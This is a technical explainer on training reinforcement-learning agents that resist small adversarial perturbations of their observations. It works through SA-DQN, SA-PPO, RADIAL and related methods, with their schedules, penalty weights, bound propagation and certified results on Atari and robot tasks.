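A NeurIPS reviewer of Zhang and colleagues' paper objected that its penalty was "exactly the same regularizer" as virtual adversarial training, which Miyato, Maeda and colleagues had introduced for classifiers in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*. For each input, that method looks for the small change that most alters the classifier's predicted probabilities, and adds the resulting KL divergence to the loss. The reviewer also named *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* as a slightly different version of the idea, and would have found Zhang and colleagues' paper more interesting if it had compared several smoothing techniques on agents.

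Virtual adversarial training is called "virtual" because it needs no correct labels. It compares the classifier's prediction for the altered input with its own prediction for the original, so Miyato and colleagues could use it on unlabelled data. An agent's observations also lack correct labels. As in SA-PPO, the KL divergence has zero gradient at the original input, so Miyato and colleagues started from a random direction and estimated how the divergence curves around the input to find the direction in which it rises fastest.

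In the published paper, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the similarity but say their justification comes from the SA-MDP. This answers part of the objection, because Theorem 5 connects the penalty to an agent's return over many decisions, which the argument for smooth classifiers does not cover. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) still credits the SA-MDP as the theoretical foundation for this research.

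The theorem, however, would equally justify any loss that keeps the total variation small, including unmodified virtual adversarial training applied to a policy. The guaranteed bounds are a clearer difference between the methods. Miyato and colleagues estimate the worst change from the curvature at the original input, which can be misleading further away, as in a network whose ReLUs switch on inside the box. SA-PPO with IBP+Backward lowers an upper bound on the change that holds for every observation in B(s). The reviewer's request for a comparison is still reasonable, because only experiments can show whether that guarantee produces better agents than a form of smoothing that takes less computation.

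## Why is the perturbation radius raised gradually, and how is the penalty weighted?

An agent that ignores its observations can have the lowest possible penalty, and only the ordinary loss keeps training from producing such a policy. But at the start of training, the network has learned almost nothing from the ordinary loss, and the penalty is at its largest because the bounds are very loose.

A rough calculation for the Atari network shows how loose these bounds can be. The network in Zhang and colleagues' experiments takes a single grey frame, and the neurons in its five layers have 64, 512, 576, 3,136 and 512 inputs each. Suppose each weight of a neuron with n inputs starts at a random value between −1/√n and 1/√n, which is a common choice. The absolute weights then average 0.5/√n, so IBP widens the intervals by a factor of about 0.5√n per layer, which is 4, 11, 12, 28 and 11 for the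 five layers. Each of the four ReLUs between them roughly halves the intervals. At ε = 1/255, every Q-value has an interval of about ±42, although the untrained network's actual Q-values are all close to 0.

The bound on the difference between two Q-values is of similar size. With κ = 0.01, it adds about 0.5 to the loss, while the temporal-difference error of 0.485 in the earlier example adds 0.12. Gradient descent can lower such a bound fastest by shrinking the weights. Halving the weights in all five layers divides the width of the intervals by 32, but it also flattens the network's response to the frame by about as much. If the agent then acts the same way everywhere, it gathers little experience that could help it learn a better policy.

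Interval width is roughly proportional to ε, so at a hundredth of the target radius the same untrained network would have intervals of about ±0.4. These are narrow enough for the ordinary loss to still influence training. Training can therefore begin with a tiny radius and enlarge it as the network learns the task and its bounds tighten. Gowal and colleagues had already done this for image classifiers.

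### The schedules

Zhang and colleagues used a different schedule for each algorithm:

| Method | No penalty | ε rises from 0 to its target | ε stays at its target |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | 1.5 million steps | 4 million steps | 0.5 million steps |
| SA-PPO, Hopper and Walker2d | none | first 732 of 976 iterations | last 244 iterations |
| SA-PPO, Humanoid | none | first three quarters of 4,882 iterations | last quarter |
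| SA-DDPG | 1 million steps | 0.5 million steps | 0.5 million steps |

Each SA-PPO iteration collects 2,048 steps of experience. The Hopper and Walker2d agents train for 2 million steps in total, and the Humanoid agent trains for 10 million. SA-PPO raises the perturbation radius linearly, while the released SA-DQN code uses a "smoothed" curve by default.

For most of training, SA-DQN uses a perturbation radius too small to change any pixel in an 8-bit image. The target radius is exactly one brightness step, so at any smaller radius the true frame is the only 8-bit image within the allowed range. The smaller radii are useful only for preparing the agent for the last 0.5 million steps, which use the target radius.

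The initial wait in SA-DQN reduces the risk that the penalty entrenches an arbitrary early preference. But by default, the code lowers the share of random moves from 100% to 5% over roughly the same 1.5 million steps, so the penalty starts just as the agent stops trying most alternatives. From then on, a wrong preference is slow to correct.

The penalty also starts abruptly, because the hinge loss penalizes any natural gap below c, even without a perturbation. The code skips the penalty while ε is 0, but as soon as ε starts to rise, the penalty applies with its full slope to every state with such a gap. With the code's default of c = 1, that is probably most states. Raising ε gradually phases in only the part of the penalty that comes from perturbations.

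SA-PPO has no such jump, which may be why it doesn't need a wait. Its penalty is 0 at ε = 0 and, for the linear policy in the previous section, grows with the square of the radius, so at a tenth of the target radius it is 1% of its full size. When Zhang and colleagues bounded an ordinary Hopper agent at the full radius, the average upper bound on the KL divergence was 32. By this rule, the bound would be about 0.3 at a tenth of the radius, and probably less, because linear relaxations are tighter over a smaller box.

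### Moving from backward bounds to IBP

A second schedule controls β, the share of the backward limit in the training limit. In the SA-DQN code, the default is

β = 1 − ε / (target ε)

Training starts with backward linear bounds alone, weights them equally with IBP when ε is halfway to its target, and uses only IBP once ε reaches the target. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar mixture for SA-PPO and SA-DDPG.

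The two-input network shows the combined effect of both schedules. The true observation is again (0.6, 0.5), the target radius is 0.1, and the weights stay fixed:

| ε | β | Backward limit | IBP limit | Training limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.450 | −0.450 | −0.450 |
| 0.025 | 0.75 | −0.400 | −0.375 | −0.394 |
| 0.050 | 0.50 | −0.350 | −0.300 | −0.325 |
| 0.075 | 0.25 | −0.300 | −0.225 | −0.244 |
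| 0.100 | 0 | −0.250 | −0.150 | −0.150 |

The training limit rises slowly at first and faster towards the end, because the box grows while the looser method gains weight. With c = 0.2, the penalty would have no effect on this state until ε was close to its target, and if only backward bounds were used, it would never have an effect.

Zhang and colleagues used this order for classifiers in 2019. When the digit classifier was trained with an older linear relaxation, its weights began to shrink and its verified error began to rise at about ε = 0.2. This is one reason to switch to IBP as the radius grows.

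The classifier loss gives the ordinary loss a weight of κ and the robust loss a weight of 1 − κ, so increasing the weight on robustness reduces the weight on unaltered images. SA-DQN and SA-PPO instead keep the ordinary loss at full weight and add a penalty multiplied by κ.

Users of the code can also set the starting β to 0 to train with IBP throughout. According to the instructions, this is faster per frame but probably needs more frames to make up for IBP's instability.

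### Choosing κ

Zhang and colleagues tried three values of κ for SA-DQN (0.005, 0.01 and 0.02) and six for SA-PPO, from 0.003 to 1.0. The largest value is 4 times the smallest for SA-DQN and 333 times the smallest for SA-PPO.

SA-DQN needs a small κ because its penalty acts directly on the Q-values and, by the earlier estimate, can inflate them by up to κ/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, that bound is 2 at κ = 0.02 but 100 at κ = 1.0, which equals the maximum possible return when every reward lies between −1 and 1. SA-PPO's penalty does not act on the value network, so a large κ does not distort the estimated returns.

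The narrow range of κ is possible because the agents train on rewards clipped to the range from −1 to 1, so reward scales hardly vary between games. Without clipping, a point in Pong is worth 1, while a single reward in RoadRunner can be worth hundreds. The hinge also has the same slope wherever it is active, so a given κ produces the same gradient with respect to the hinge's input in every game.

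A KL divergence has no reward units, but its size depends on the number of joints, the perturbation radius and how random the policy is. The same κ can therefore give a weak penalty for one robot and an overwhelming one for another. The penalty can also go from weak to strong during a single run as the policy becomes less random.

The problem of units is clearest in SA-DDPG. The grid of penalty weights ran from 0.1 to 3 for InvertedPendulum and Reacher, and from 30 to 1,000 for the other robots. Zhang and colleagues attribute the smaller values to the low dimensionality of the two tasks. The scale of the rewards probably also matters, at least for Reacher, because DDPG's policy network maximizes a Q-value directly and the researchers didn't rescale the rewards. An ordinary agent averaged about −4 per episode on Reacher and about 3,300 on Hopper, so a penalty noticeable on Reacher could be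 negligible on Hopper.

Raising κ tightens the bounds but lowers performance, as Zhang and colleagues note for SA-PPO. The choice of κ therefore depends on how much reward a user will give up in undisturbed runs, and on which attacks the user tests. When Andam and colleagues retrained SA-PPO in 2026, they tried κ values of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, along with several learning rates. They kept the agents that did well without an attack, then discarded those that did badly against 40 attackers, and ran their full set of attacks only on the rest.

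Zhang and colleagues left the other settings of PPO and DDPG unchanged. For a new Atari game, they advise first finding settings that work for ordinary DQN and then tuning only κ.

### Which parts of the recipe matter?

Zhang and colleagues didn't publish an ablation of the schedules, so their results don't show how an SA-DQN agent would do with the full radius from the first step, without the initial wait, or with β fixed. They compared searching with bounding, but both versions used the same ε schedule.

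That shared schedule suggests that loose bounds are not the only reason for starting with a small radius. The versions that use PGD or SGLD have no loose bounds, because a gradient search never overestimates the worst case. But in those versions, a strong penalty still rewards an untrained policy for ignoring its observations.

Experiments by Andam and colleagues in 2026 offer some indirect evidence that the radius doesn't always need to rise gradually. They raised it gradually over 75% of training for their SA-PPO agents but trained agents using a new group of methods at the full radius from the beginning, and those agents learned their tasks without collapsing. However, the new methods also replaced the fixed κ, which could affect how much the schedule matters.

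### Learning the weight during training

The new methods go by the name RaC, for "Robustness as a Constraint". Instead of asking how much weight robustness deserves, the user states how much return the agent may lose under attack. RaC-SA, the version built on the SA-PPO penalty, tries to solve this problem at each update:

maximize J(π) subject to J(π) − J(π under attack) ≤ Δ, where Δ = η × |J(current policy)|

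J is the average discounted return, and η is the share of J that the agent may lose. If J is 250 for the current policy and η is 20%, the return may fall by up to 50.

Nobody can compute the loss under the worst attack exactly, so Andam and colleagues use the corrected version of Theorem 5, with Pinsker's inequality, as an estimate:

C = 2R/(1−γ)² × √( average KL / 2 )

R is the largest absolute reward in the latest batch of experience, since the true maximum is unknown. The constraint omits the term for the change between successive policies, so satisfying it doesn't guarantee a loss below Δ.

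A standard way to handle a constraint is to subtract λ × (C − Δ) from the objective, where λ is a Lagrange multiplier. A fixed κ amounts to a multiplier that never changes. RaC-SA adjusts it after each batch:

λ ← max{ 0, λ + ν × (C − Δ) }

where ν is a step size. Suppose λ is 0.30, ν is 0.001 and Δ is 50. If C is 70, the constraint fails and λ rises to 0.32. If C is 40, λ falls to 0.29.

The policy update has to cope with the huge factor in C, which is 20,000 × R at γ = 0.99. Andam and colleagues therefore rescale the gradient of C to the same length as the gradient of the return:

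update direction = ∇J − λ × ( ‖∇J‖ / ‖∇C‖ ) × ∇C

If the gradient of the return has length 2 and the gradient of C has length 5,000, the ratio is 0.0004, and a λ of 0.5 makes the penalty's rescaled gradient half as long as the return's. Rescaling removes the dependence on units that made the κ grids so different, so λ = 0.5 means the same for every robot. With a fixed κ, the KL penalty's gradient shrinks as the policy becomes steadier and the penalty nears its minimum. After rescaling, the penalty's gradient shrinks relative to the return's only if λ decreases.

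Whether λ does fall is doubtful. The return cannot exceed R/(1−γ), so Δ is at most ηR/(1−γ), and the constraint can hold only if

√( average KL / 2 ) ≤ η(1−γ)/2

At γ = 0.99 and η = 20%, the right-hand side is 0.001. The Hopper agent that Zhang and colleagues trained with SA-PPO had an average KL limit of about 0.12, which makes the left-hand side 0.25, or 250 times the right-hand side. If RaC-SA agents have a similar KL limit, λ must rise after almost every batch until it reaches its cap, which Andam and colleagues chose from 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The cap would then act as a fixed weight for much of the training. A plot of λ would show whether this happened, but they plot only the returns.

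They tested three values of η. The scores below are average rewards under Robust Sarsa, an attack that learns to predict the agent's return and then picks observations that lower the prediction. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner.

| Tolerance η | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,476 ± 64 | 1,057 ± 10 | 4,858 ± 1,823 |
| 20% | 4,435 ± 125 | 1,226 ± 918 | 4,564 ± 165 |
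| 50% | 4,802 ± 93 | 610 ± 1,170 | 1,679 ± 1,520 |

If η worked as intended, a stricter tolerance would generally give a smaller loss under attack. That happened on Walker2d, but the loosest tolerance worked best on HalfCheetah. A related method with a different robustness loss scored 888 on HalfCheetah at 10% and 4,680 at 20%. Andam and colleagues don't recommend a single value, but they find 20% the most consistent across both methods and all three robots. In their main comparison, RaC-SA clearly beat SA-PPO on two of the three robots. Its scores there match the best entry in each column, so the tolerance differed from robot to robot.

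The method therefore replaces one setting with several. Andam and colleagues searched four values of κ for SA-PPO. For RaC-SA they considered four step sizes for λ, four caps, and three tolerances, which makes 48 combinations. The tolerance is at least easier to interpret than κ, since a user can say what loss is acceptable before training.

### Training time

On a single GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, Atari training took about 15 hours for ordinary DQN, 40 for SA-DQN with a gradient search and 50 for SA-DQN with bounds. The SA-DQN runs use no penalty for the first quarter of training. If that quarter ran at the ordinary speed, each later step with bounds took about 37 milliseconds, compared with 9 for ordinary DQN. Trying all three values of κ on all four games with bounds would take about 600 hours, which helps explain why so few values were tried.

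The computation time also limited the length of training. The agents trained on 6 million frames, while most published DQN agents train on 20 million. At the same speed, training on 20 million frames with bounds would take about a week per agent.

Robots take much less time to train. Zhang and colleagues found that 10 SGLD steps, each a tenth of the current radius, were enough for SA-PPO, and total training time grew by far less than a factor of 10. In 2026, Andam and colleagues trained for 2 million steps on ordinary processors in 2.19 hours with SA-PPO and 2.5 hours with RaC-SA. They attribute the extra 19 minutes to the gradient rescaling. Searching over settings takes longer. With everything else fixed, one run for each κ takes about 9 hours, and one run for each of the 48 RaC-SA combinations takes 120 hours.

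## What other training losses have been built on the same bounds?

Other losses are designed to avoid two weaknesses of SA-DQN's hinge loss. The hinge loss can push Q-values away from the returns they should predict, and it does not distinguish harmless changes of action from disastrous ones.

### A student trained with certified losses

Mirman, Fischer and Vechev proposed the first of these losses in 2018, before SA-DQN. Fischer and colleagues developed it the following year into Robust Student-DQN, the system with a separate student network described earlier. The student can train on guaranteed bounds as well as on attacked frames, and Zhang and colleagues describe training on the bounds as applying a certified defence for classifiers. The label is the Q-network's preferred action, and bound propagation gives an upper limit on how far any other action's score can rise above the label's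 score within B(s). A classification loss then uses these worst-case scores in place of the student's actual scores.

Suppose the student has the same outputs as the two-input network. Its scores of 1.2 and 0.75 give "left" a probability of 61% on the true observation. The IBP limit of −0.15 guarantees a probability of at least 54% anywhere in the box, and training raises this lower bound.

The student's scores don't predict returns, so training can spread them apart without making any prediction wrong. The labels also give a stronger guarantee than SA-DQN's penalty. Xu, Li and Yu's imitation inequality applies directly to the attacked student and the undisturbed Q-network. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the attacked student's return is below the Q-network's by at most 20,000 times the discount-weighted share of the Q-network's visited states in which an attack can make the student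 choose an action other than the label. This limit covers losses from poor copying as well as from attacks. SA-DQN's penalty only compares an agent with its own undisturbed play, which may be poor.

The method doesn't carry over to continuous actions because a classification loss needs a finite list of labels. If a robot's teacher policy chose a torque of 0.200 and the student chose 0.201, the student would have the wrong label but nearly the right action. Almost any change to the observation would also change the torque slightly, so the action couldn't be certified as unchanged. A designer could instead bound the distance between the two torques, but that is a regression loss, much like SA-DDPG's penalty with the teacher's action as the reference point.

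### RADIAL's loss for Q-networks

Oikarinen and colleagues went back to a single network in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*. Their framework, RADIAL, compares the interval of possible Q-values for the action taken with the interval for each alternative. The loss grows with the overlap between the two intervals, multiplied by the difference between the actions' Q-values:

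adversarial loss = Σ cost(y) × overlap(y)

cost(y) = max{ 0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, y) }

overlap(y) = max{ 0, highest Q(ŝ, y) − lowest Q(ŝ, a) + ½ cost(y) }

Here a is the action taken in the stored transition, the sum runs over all other actions y, and the highest and lowest values are guaranteed limits over B(s). The last term is a margin that requires the two intervals to be separated by at least half the difference between the Q-values at the true observation.

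Two states show how this differs from the hinge. The agent goes left in both. For simplicity, suppose that the Q-values can shift independently by the amounts shown and that both losses use the same limits.

| | Nearly equal actions | Costly mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Q-left | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Q-right | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Largest shift of each Q-value | 0.05 | 0.445 |
| Worst gap, right minus left | 0.09 | 0.09 |
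| SA-DQN's hinge loss | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| RADIAL's loss | 0.00095 | 0.392 |

An attacker can make the agent go right in either state. The hinge loss is 0.09 in both, although going right is worse by 0.01 in the first state and by 0.80 in the second. RADIAL's loss is about 400 times larger in the second state, and its slope with respect to the worst gap is 80 times larger.

RADIAL's margin is also compatible with correct Q-values. In the state where the mistake is serious, the loss reaches zero once neither Q-value can shift by more than 0.2, even if the Q-values stay at 1.00 and 0.20. The hinge with c = 1 would stay active, because the correct gap is 0.80.

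RADIAL's loss can still push on the Q-values. While the intervals are too close, the network can reduce the loss either by narrowing them or by raising Q-left and lowering Q-right. For Atari, Oikarinen and colleagues weighted the ordinary loss by 0.8 and the adversarial loss by 0.2, which corresponds to κ = 0.25 in SA-DQN's notation. With a slope of 0.80, the push in the costly state is 0.20, compared with 0.01 for SA-DQN at κ = 0.01. But RADIAL's push ends when the intervals are narrow enough.

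Training must also treat the cost as a constant when it computes the gradient. Otherwise the network could lower the loss by making the actions look equally good. If the Q-value difference in the costly state shrank from 0.80 to 0.70 and the intervals kept their widths, the loss would fall from 0.392 to 0.378. With the cost held at 0.80, the same change raises the loss to 0.472, so gradient descent moves the Q-values apart.

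When Oikarinen and colleagues required a margin of three quarters of the difference, the agents' scores on Bank Heist and RoadRunner were low but identical at every attack strength. They think the requirement was too strict and the policy collapsed to a simple one. An agent that ignores its observations would produce this pattern.

Because the loss uses the action taken rather than the one the network prefers, a transition adds nothing to the loss if a random exploratory move happened to have the lowest Q-value. Oikarinen and colleagues tried a symmetric loss that also penalizes overlap when the alternative has the higher Q-value. It scored lower in undisturbed play on both games they tested, and they suspect that it made wrong Q-values harder to correct, which is also a risk with SA-DQN.

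### Looser bounds and a trained starting point

RADIAL bounds each action's Q-value separately, which loses some of the cancellation that SA-DQN gets by bounding the difference between Q-values. In the two-input network, the IBP intervals overlap by 0.35 and the margin adds 0.225, so RADIAL's loss is 0.45 × 0.575 ≈ 0.26. Exact bounds on the difference would give a loss of 0, because the true worst gap of −0.25 satisfies the margin.

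RADIAL recovers part of this cancellation by using a dueling network, which computes each Q-value as the sum of a state value and an action advantage. Only the advantages determine which action is best, so RADIAL keeps the state value at its undisturbed level and bounds the advantages alone. A change that raises every Q-value through the state value therefore does not increase the overlap.

RADIAL uses plain IBP, and Oikarinen and colleagues found that IBP+Backward gave it no consistent benefit. SA-DQN was more sensitive to the choice of bounds. When they trained it with IBP alone, it still learned Pong but scored 0 on Bank Heist. This supports Zhang and colleagues' decision to start with backward bounds, at least for harder games.

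The two methods also start from different networks, which may explain some of that difference. RADIAL starts with a DQN agent already trained for 6 million steps, whose ranking of actions is no longer arbitrary, and trains it for another 4.5 million with the adversarial loss. This loss is exactly 0 at ε = 0, so it also starts smoothly, unlike the hinge. Comparing final scores therefore tests the whole training procedure as well as the loss. RADIAL agents train for 10.5 million steps, compared with 6 million for SA-DQN. They still took only 17 hours, including the ordinary training, compared with 35 for SA-DQN on the same hardware, because their updates need less computation and happen less often.

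Oikarinen and colleagues also tried a more direct loss, an upper bound on the temporal-difference loss over the whole box. It uses the squared distance to the farther end of each action's Q-value interval, measured from the target for the action taken and from the current Q-value for every other action.

Suppose the agent in the two-input network went left and the target is 1.3. The ordinary squared error is (1.3 − 1.2)² = 0.01. The interval for Q-left, [0.9, 1.6], contributes 0.4² = 0.16, and the interval for Q-right, [0.45, 1.25], contributes 0.5² = 0.25, for a total of 0.41. This loss penalizes every wide interval, including those that can't affect the choice of action, and penalizing those restricts the network without making it more robust. The overlap loss gave better results on all four games.

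### RADIAL's loss for PPO

The overlap loss needs a separate output for each action, so it fails on continuous actions for much the same reason as the student's labels. For PPO, RADIAL instead uses an upper bound on the ordinary loss. It replaces the probability of each sampled action by a pessimistic limit over B(s):

- If the advantage is positive or zero, it uses the lowest probability that any allowed observation could give the action.
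- If the advantage is negative, it uses the highest.

The rest of the PPO formula stays the same. For a Gaussian policy, these limits follow from the bounds on the mean, because an action becomes less likely as the mean moves away from it.

Take a single joint with a mean of 0.2, bounds of [0.1, 0.4] on that mean, and a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose the agent sampled a torque of 0.5, and the policy hasn't changed since. PPO's ratio is then 1. The lowest probability occurs when the mean is 0.1, at a distance of 0.4 from the action:

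lowest ratio = exp( −½ × (0.4² − 0.3²) / 0.5² ) = 0.87

The highest ratio is 1.17, which occurs when the mean is 0.4. The loss is −0.87 instead of −1 for a good action with an advantage of 1, and 1.17 instead of 1 for a bad action with an advantage of −1. Training can reduce either loss by moving the mean in the right direction or by narrowing its bounds.

This pressure remains under PPO's clipping even when the bounds are wide. With a standard deviation of 0.125, the lowest ratio for the good action falls to 0.11, below the clipping limit of 0.8, but the gradient remains because PPO takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms. The gradient vanishes only once the lowest probability of a good action has risen by 20%, or the highest probability of a bad one has fallen by 20%.

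SA-PPO's KL penalty depends on how far the action distribution can shift, regardless of the actions' value. RADIAL's loss also depends on the advantage. In the example, the possible attack adds 0.13 to the loss if the advantage is 1, but only 0.0013 if it is 0.01.

The bound is more pessimistic than the result of any single attack. The worst mean is 0.1 for a good torque of 0.5 and 0.4 for a good torque of 0.0. An attacker can show only one observation at a time, so it can't minimize the probability of both good actions at once.

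### Why combine RADIAL with the SA penalty?

RADIAL measures the immediate cost of a changed action, using advantages that assume the agent acts normally afterwards. A sustained attack breaks that assumption. Andam and colleagues proved a bound that adds the missing part:

loss of return ≤ (average cost)/(1−γ) + αA × (average total variation)

The average cost is RADIAL's loss without the clipping: the average of minus the advantage when the agent visits its usual states but takes the attacked actions there. The second term has the form of the SA penalty, with the constant

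αA = 2γ × (largest absolute advantage) / (1−γ)²

The first average would equal the loss exactly if it were taken over the states that the agent visits under attack. The second term accounts for the agent's drift away from its usual states, as in the proof of Theorem 5.

For example, suppose a robot can take a road or a cliff path, and each gives a reward of 1 per step. It normally takes the road, where no allowed change to the observation affects its actions. An attacker can make it take the cliff path and then step off, after which its reward is −1 per step. At γ = 0.99, the attack lowers its return from 100 to −98.

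The average drop in reward that RADIAL measures is 0 here, because choosing the cliff path doesn't reduce reward if the robot then walks normally, and the robot's usual states don't include the path itself. The SA penalty isn't 0, because an attack can change the choice of route. RADIAL's dependence on the drop in reward is therefore a weakness in this case, and the hinge would have an advantage because it doesn't depend on that drop.

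The bound explains why the two losses complement each other, but it isn't a tighter guarantee. In the cliff example, the largest absolute advantage is 200, so αA is 3.96 million. The starting state has 1% of the discount weight, so the average total variation is 0.01 and the bound is 39,600, even though returns can differ by at most 200. The corrected Theorem 5 gives 200 for the same attack, close to the actual loss of 198. The new constant is smaller than the old one only if no advantage exceeds about 1.01 times the largest reward, and advantages usually accumulate over many steps.

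WocaR, introduced by Liang and colleagues in 2022, trains the policy towards actions with a high estimated return under attack. Andam and colleagues derive a bound for it that contains twice the SA term of the corrected theorem. This bound is a weaker argument for combining the losses, because its WocaR term is the negative of the loss of return being bounded, so moving it to the left-hand side gives back the corrected theorem.

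Experiments support combining the losses better than the constants do. On all three robots that Andam and colleagues tested, adding the SA penalty improved both methods under every type of attack. They also built RaC-Radial, which puts both terms of the RADIAL bound into the constraint described in the previous section and adjusts their joint weight during training.

### Separating Q-values in a radio receiver

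The idea of removing overlap has also been used in wireless communication. In *DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained agents to keep a radio link working while jammers transmit on the same frequencies. One network chooses the channel for a longer period, and two others choose the transmission power and the modulation at shorter intervals. The agents' observations include measured jamming power, which may be wrong by up to a known amount.

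One of their two methods uses PGD to find the worst measurement error and takes the best action at the true state as the label, much like the search version of SA-DQN. The other, NQC-DDQN, computes the interval of each Q-value over all allowed errors and compresses the intervals until the best action's interval no longer overlaps the others. In simulations, the PGD agents' performance varied slightly with the error, while NQC-DDQN's stayed completely stable within the chosen tolerance.

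Interval bounds suit this task better than they suit Atari. The power network receives only a time index and one noisy power reading, compared with the 7,056 pixels of a game frame, so far fewer errors can add up in its first layer.

### Does robustness need a penalty at all?

SA-DQN and RADIAL both add a robustness term to the ordinary loss, on the assumption that an agent that maximizes its undisturbed return may be fragile. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, dispute this for most states. They assume that the truly best action is the same for every observation in B(s). An agent with perfect Q-values would then choose the same action whatever the adversary showed it, and so lose nothing under attack. On this view, agents are fragile because their Q-values contain errors, and a penalty that lowers ordinary performance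 is the wrong remedy.

The assumption fails in the three-state example of Zhang and colleagues, where the adversary can make any state look like any other. Li and colleagues prove that exceptions can occur only within ε of a state where the best actions tie or the perfect Q-values jump, and argue that such states are rare in complex tasks. But even a small region of states matters if the agent spends much of its time there. An agent balancing a pole, for instance, stays close to the point where the best push switches from left to right.

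They attribute the fragility to how training measures error. Ordinary Q-learning keeps the average error small, but a small average can hide narrow spikes of large error. Suppose states lie on a line from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01. A network's Q-values are correct except in 100 evenly spaced spikes, each 0.00001 wide, where an error of 1 makes the wrong action look best. The average error is only 0.001, and the agent chooses correctly in 99.9% of states. Yet every state is within ε of a spike, so the adversary can always reach one.

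A limit on the largest error rules this out. If no Q-value is wrong by more than 0.1, the ranking of two actions can be wrong only where their true values differ by at most 0.2. Li and colleagues prove that there are tasks in which a small average error leaves almost every state open to attack, while a small maximum error leaves only the states in a narrow band around the point where the best action changes. The proof shows that such spikes are possible but doesn't establish that they cause the failures of actual DQN agents.

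Nobody can measure the largest error over all states, so Li and colleagues train their agent, CAR-DQN, on a substitute for it. The substitute replaces the ordinary loss, with no separate penalty for changed actions. RADIAL's rejected loss had a similar aim. It bounded the largest temporal-difference error within each box, but also penalized the width of every other action's interval. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) extends the argument to methods that train a policy directly, such as PPO.

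## What happened to agents trained this way on Atari games?

Zhang and colleagues tested SA-DQN on the four Atari games that Fischer and colleagues had used for their student networks. In Pong, the agent tries to hit a ball past an opponent, and the first side to reach 21 points wins. In Freeway, it guides a chicken across a busy road and earns a point for each crossing. In Bank Heist, it drives through a maze robbing banks, and in RoadRunner, it collects seeds while a coyote chases it.

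Every DQN and SA-DQN agent trained on 6 million frames. The researchers averaged each agent's reward over 50 episodes, both without an attack and under 10 steps of PGD with ε = 1/255. Each table entry gives the natural reward, the reward under attack and the action certification rate.

| Agent | Pong | Freeway | Bank Heist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 21.0 / −21.0 / 0 | 34.0 / 0.0 / 0 | 1,308 / 56 / 0 | 45,534 / 0 / 0 |
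| Adversarial training, half the frames attacked | 10.1 / −21.0 / 0 | 25.4 / 0.0 / 0 | 1,126 / 9 / 0 | 22,944 / 14 / 0 |
| Certified student | 19.7 / 18.1 / not given | 32.9 / 32.5 / not given | 239 / 191 / not given | 12,107 / 5,753 / not given |
| SA-DQN with PGD | 21.0 / 21.0 / 0 | 33.9 / 23.7 / 0 | 1,245 / 1,006 / 0 | 34,032 / 20,402 / 0 |
| SA-DQN with bounds | 21.0 / 21.0 / 1.000 | 30.0 / 30.0 / 1.000 | 1,235 / 1,232 / 0.984 | 44,638 / 44,732 / 0.475 |

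A change of one brightness step per pixel made the ordinary agent lose every point at Pong and score nothing at RoadRunner. The largest drop among the SA-DQN agents trained with bounds was 3 points out of 1,235, on Bank Heist. Their average on RoadRunner rose by 94 points under attack, but this is noise, because scores varied so much between episodes that each average is uncertain by about 1,000 points. A longer attack with 50 steps of PGD did no further damage in any game.

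Robust training somewhat reduced reward in undisturbed play. The Freeway score fell from 34 to 30, or 12%, and the Bank Heist score fell by 6%. The difference on RoadRunner is too small to distinguish from noise.

The agents trained with PGD did worse under attack than those trained with bounds, although the test used the same kind of search as their training. They lost 19% of their reward on Bank Heist, 30% on Freeway and 40% on RoadRunner. They matched the agents trained with bounds only on Pong.

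The student was tested against a weaker attack, PGD with four steps. It still did better on Freeway than SA-DQN with bounds, with and without an attack. Its low score on Bank Heist is weak evidence about robust training, because the ordinary DQN agent of Fischer and colleagues scored only 222 there. Much of SA-DQN's advantage in that game comes from starting with a better DQN agent.

### What the certification rates guarantee

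For the Pong agent trained with bounds, every action in the test episodes was certified, so its score of 21 holds under any attack within ε = 1/255. The Freeway agent's certification rate is also 1.000, but that figure is rounded, so a few steps may have been uncertified.

The game starts randomly, so this guarantee covers only the tested starts. Zhang and colleagues consider it impractical to check every possible start, and compare this to image classification, where a certified defence usually gives a guarantee for a particular test set and not for every possible image. If the 50 starts were independent random draws and all 50 episodes were fully certified, then at least 94% of starts lead to fully certified episodes, with 95% confidence.

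A certification rate of 0 is harder to interpret. The PGD-trained Pong agent kept its perfect score under attack, but the bounds could not certify any of its actions. Its training never tightened the bounds, so they may be too loose to prove anything about a network that is in fact fairly robust.

On RoadRunner, the rate of 0.475 means that more than half of the agent's steps have no guarantee. The rate doesn't show at how many of these steps an attack could switch the action, and how many lack a guarantee only because the bounds are too loose. It also doesn't show how much harm a switched action would do, which could range from none to ending the game.

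To guarantee a score anyway, a researcher would have to play out up to mⁿ continuations, where m is the number of possible actions at each of n uncertified steps. (The paper misprints this as nᵐ.) Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the bounds leave two possible actions at each uncertified step. At Bank Heist's certification rate of 0.984, the episode would have 16 uncertified steps and 65,536 continuations, which a computer could play through. At RoadRunner's rate, it would have 525 and about 10¹⁵⁸ continuations. These numbers assume that the rate stays the same after a wrong action. It may not, because the agent may then see frames unlike those it usually meets.

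### Following the worst action the bounds allow

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* proposed a test that needs less computation, the Greedy Worst-Case Reward. At every step, the test lists the actions that the bounds cannot rule out and makes the agent take the one with the lowest Q-value. This requires one continuation per episode instead of mⁿ.

The greedy choice may not be the most harmful in the long run, so the test can miss the true worst case. Oikarinen and colleagues checked it against a full search on a small Freeway task, in which the agent had 80 frames to score its first point. The two methods agreed in every episode at three of the five radii, and in 37 of 40 episodes at the other two. In the remaining episodes, the greedy test overestimated the agent's worst-case performance.

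At ε = 1/255, SA-DQN agents trained with bound propagation kept rewards of 21 on Pong, 30 on Freeway and 1,196.5 on Bank Heist. On RoadRunner, the agent's greedy worst-case reward was 0, although the same agent scored 44,300 under PGD attack.

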